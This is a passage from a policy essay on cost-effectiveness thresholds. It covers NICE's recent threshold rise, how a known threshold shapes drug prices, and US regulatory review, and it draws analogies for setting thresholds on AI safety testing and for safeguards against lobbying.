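NICE says that it can't apply the "rule of rescue", the urge to save an identifiable person whatever the cost, but Charlton argues that its treatment of rare diseases follows the rule in practice. Most of the drugs involved offer large gains to people with life-shortening conditions, and there are so few patients that committee members may hear from a large share of them. The committee can't hear from the people who lose out when money goes to these drugs, because nobody knows who they are. A society might have good reasons to spend more on rare diseases, but Charlton found that NICE had never fully explained them.

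An exception to the threshold also creates demand for more exceptions. Companies and patient groups want their drugs assessed under the rare-disease scheme because its threshold is easier to meet, and NICE sets strict entry criteria. Respondents to the 2025 consultation complained of a "cliff edge" between the two thresholds. According to DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026), the rise in the standard threshold doesn't apply to the rare-disease scheme, but the new ministerial power does, so campaigners can now lobby a minister.

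### A known threshold becomes a price

A drug company that knows the threshold can work out the most it can charge:

**Highest price = QALYs gained × threshold + savings on other care**

Suppose a drug gives each patient an extra half a QALY and saves £2,000 of other care. At £30,000 per QALY, the company can charge up to £17,000. At £35,000 it can charge £19,500, or 15 per cent more. If the new value set also raises the measured gain to 0.55 QALYs, the limit becomes £21,250, a quarter above the original price. Changing the unit of benefit can matter as much as changing the threshold, and it attracts less attention. Appraisers should measure the displaced care with the new value set too, because otherwise they count the gains on a more generous scale than the losses.

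If a company charges the full limit, its drug brings no net health benefit, even when the threshold is exactly right. Patients who take the drug gain half a QALY, others lose the same amount, and the NHS sees a net gain only when the patent ends and the price falls. If the threshold is too high, every sale until then causes a net loss.

Cross and colleagues expect the higher range mostly to raise prices, because NICE already recommended nearly everything it evaluated. If the NHS would have spent £20 million a year on each of 70 new medicines and their prices rise by 15 per cent, it pays an extra £210 million a year for the same health. Four additional medicines at £20 million each would cost £80 million and bring new health. The £210 million is an upper estimate, because not every company will charge the limit. Murray points out that companies can't resubmit medicines NICE has already recommended,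 so the effect is limited to new ones. Even before the rise, the median price NICE accepted had climbed close to the top of the old range.

Companies can also respond to the timing of a threshold change. *Have NICE's increased cost-effectiveness thresholds improved technology appraisal outcomes?*, by the consultants Andrews and Macaulay, found that companies failed to submit evidence in 26.7 per cent of appraisals between the announcement and the change, and in 19.2 per cent in the three months afterwards. Andrews and Macaulay suggest that some companies were waiting for the better terms. The numbers are small enough that a handful of drugs could explain the difference, but waiting would have been sensible.

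The pharmaceutical industry is also asking for a higher threshold. ABPI's *We're not doing everything we can* calculates that the old upper limit of £30,000 would be about £57,000 if it had risen with inflation since 1999. Inflation is a good reason to re-estimate the threshold, because the cost of producing health elsewhere in the NHS changes too, but it doesn't justify scaling up a figure that was originally based on judgement.

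### How the same pressure could reach AI rules

An AI developer pays for safety tests rather than selling them to the regulator, so a developer that wanted to avoid a test would gain by reporting a cost above a known threshold. Suppose a test is expected to prevent two deaths. At $14.2 million per death, it is worthwhile if it costs less than $28.4 million. A developer that expects to pay $20 million can make the test appear not worthwhile by reporting $30 million, and the regulator has no cost records of its own to check the claim against. Independent testers sell the test, so they gain by pricing it just below the threshold. If a law requires the test and few firms can run it, those firms can charge almost $28.4 million and leave the public with hardly any net benefit.

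A regulator can reduce overstatement by collecting cost estimates from several developers and asking why one developer's estimate is far higher than the rest. But there are only a few frontier developers, and they might all overstate their costs. Cost records from the rule's first year would be better evidence, provided the regulator can revise the rule. Training more testers would lower the price of testing.

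Rivalry with China could put pressure on the threshold in AI, as trade did in medicines. British ministers argued that refusing the deal would have meant tariffs, cancelled investment and delayed drugs. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so the argument is hard to refute. A developer can likewise argue that a safety rule would hand the lead to China, and may be right. The appraisal should count the possible loss of that lead as a cost of delay, with a stated probability and size, so that others can challenge the estimate. If an official instead halves the value of a prevented death to account for competition with China, every other safety rule becomes harder to justify, including rules that cause no delay.

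Exemptions are likely to grow because the people who benefit from them can organise. A start-up can show a legislator what an audit costs, and a hospital can describe the model it is waiting for, but the people the audit might save don't know who they are. The rule of rescue can also lead to safety spending that does little good. After a widely reported death, a legislature might order a test that takes 30 evaluator-weeks and prevents six expected deaths. In the imaginary testing centre, taking those weeks from the monitoring test would lead to 30 deaths elsewhere that it would have prevented. A legislature can still make the exception, but it should publish its reasons and the trade-off of five deaths for each one prevented.

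### Who checks the analysis in the United States

OIRA, the White House office that reviews federal rules, is the main check on agencies' calculations. Presidents since Ronald Reagan have told agencies to show that a rule's benefits outweigh or justify its costs. Graham and Noe (2026), who both worked at OIRA under George W. Bush, argue in *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review?* that OIRA's permanent staff bring a wider view than an agency absorbed in its own mission. President Trump extended OIRA's review to independent agencies in February 2025. OIRA doesn't review Acts of Congress or state laws, so it would not have checked Senator Warner's bill or the Illinois audits.

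OIRA also works for the president, who wants some rules issued and others dropped. In *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*, Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi (2026) accept that earlier governments issued favoured rules without adequate analysis, and that the Biden administration altered the guidance to support its social justice policies. They think the current changes go further. Besides the cost cap, which ignores lost benefits, a 2025 order directs agencies to repeal rules they consider unlawful and to skip the usual cost-benefit analysis when they do. A later memo gives OIRA 14 days to review the clearest cases.

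In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited nitrogen oxide pollution from gas turbines without putting a figure on the health benefits, breaking with about 30 years of practice. It cited uncertainty about how pollution spreads, how much harm it does and how to value early deaths. Fraas and colleagues object that the EPA's analysis gave companies' costs and savings in dollars but described the health effects only in words, although the final rule was less strict and so gave up some health benefits. Uncertainty about benefits is a reason to publish a range of estimates. AI risk is far more uncertain than harm from air pollution, so an AI regulator that copied the EPA would count the full cost of each safety requirement in dollars but none of its benefit.

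Courts can make an agency weigh costs. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court held that no regulation is "appropriate" if it does significantly more harm than good. In *Loper Bright* (2024), it stopped judges from deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws, so Graham and Noe expect judges to demand more cost-benefit reasoning. In 2026, a Texas court struck down a federal rule on company mergers, partly because the regulator hadn't shown that the benefits bore a reasonable relationship to the costs. An AI regulator that offered only a break-even probability might face the same complaint, so it would also need evidence that the rule could reduce the risk by that much.

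Lawsuits are an uneven check on regulators because a company can easily show a judge what a rule costs it, while someone facing a slightly higher chance of a catastrophe may struggle to show any injury. Fraas and colleagues suggest that Congress could give the public a second opinion by having its own agencies, such as the Congressional Budget Office, estimate the effects of major rules and repeals. They admit that this wouldn't make the executive branch act on those estimates.

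### Safeguards

NICE already had independent committees and published methods, but the government still changed the threshold that the committees must apply. Protecting the appraisers is not enough if a minister can choose the threshold without saying what would be given up as a result.

The Office of Health Economics, which receives industry money, accepts that elected ministers should arguably set the threshold. In *NICE's new cost-effectiveness threshold*, it asks for a transparent and predictable process, with independent experts advising on the evidence and a clear statement of what each change should achieve. Both the York researchers and the industry could probably accept this, though they would disagree about which experts to appoint.

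One option is to publish both an opportunity cost estimated by independent experts and a policy threshold set by ministers, who would explain any gap between the two. A minister who set £30,000 when the experts had estimated £15,000 would be stating openly that the NHS should give up two QALYs for each one gained from a drug at that price. For AI, the experts would estimate what an evaluator-week achieves in the work a new mandate would displace, and elected officials would choose the value of a prevented death.

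Finding independent experts is harder in AI than in health. Many people who understand frontier testing work for a developer, used to, or need one to give them access to its models. A committee could include a minority of such people alongside health economists and nuclear safety specialists, who know less about AI but don't depend on its developers. Publishing the methods behind the threshold has a drawback, because companies can see where to apply pressure. Secrecy would be worse, because companies that often deal with the regulator would soon work out the threshold, while the public could not.

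A fixed timetable for new estimates would stop ministers and lobbyists from choosing when to revise the threshold. NICE left its range unchanged for so long that almost any change was bound to look political. The Office of Health Economics warns that frequent or unplanned changes would create uncertainty for companies. For drugs, a review every few years seems reasonable, but the supply of AI evaluators could double in a year, so the threshold for their time needs an annual update. If collecting the data took four evaluator-weeks from the imaginary centre's least useful test, the update would lead to 1.6 expected deaths, but a single better choice of test could easily prevent more than that. A new threshold should also apply from the day officials announce it, so that nobody gains by waiting.

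### Does a single number hide value judgements?

Many critics object to thresholds on principle, because reducing a decision to a single number hides the moral choices behind it. The usual example is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY). Ten more years of life count as ten QALYs for a person in full health, but as six for a person whose disability lowers their quality-of-life score to 0.6. Disability campaigners consider this discriminatory, and the Affordable Care Act of 2010 barred Medicare from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide what it covers.

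The value of a statistical life avoids that problem by counting every death equally, but it involves other judgements. It treats a child's death and a 90-year-old's as the same loss. It leaves out a lasting loss of human control over AI unless people die. It also ignores whether the people at risk had any say, though much of the risk from an American model falls on people who can't vote for the officials regulating it.

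People who refuse to use a number still have to make these judgements. A health service with a fixed budget has to turn some patients away, and without a threshold those patients find it harder to see why or to compare their treatment with anyone else's. Appraisers can also change the number to answer an objection, for instance by counting each added year of life equally whatever the patient's health. For AI, they can report effects such as loss of control separately and let elected officials overrule the result, as long as the officials give reasons. Because economists had published estimates of what NHS spending achieves, Cross and colleagues could calculate a cost for the 2025 deal when ministers wouldn't publish their own figure, and the critics could show which assumptions they disputed.

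The objection still has some force, because a number is easy to change. The British government raised the amount the NHS may pay for every future medicine by changing one range and one scoring table. Interfering in 70 separate decisions a year would have been much harder.
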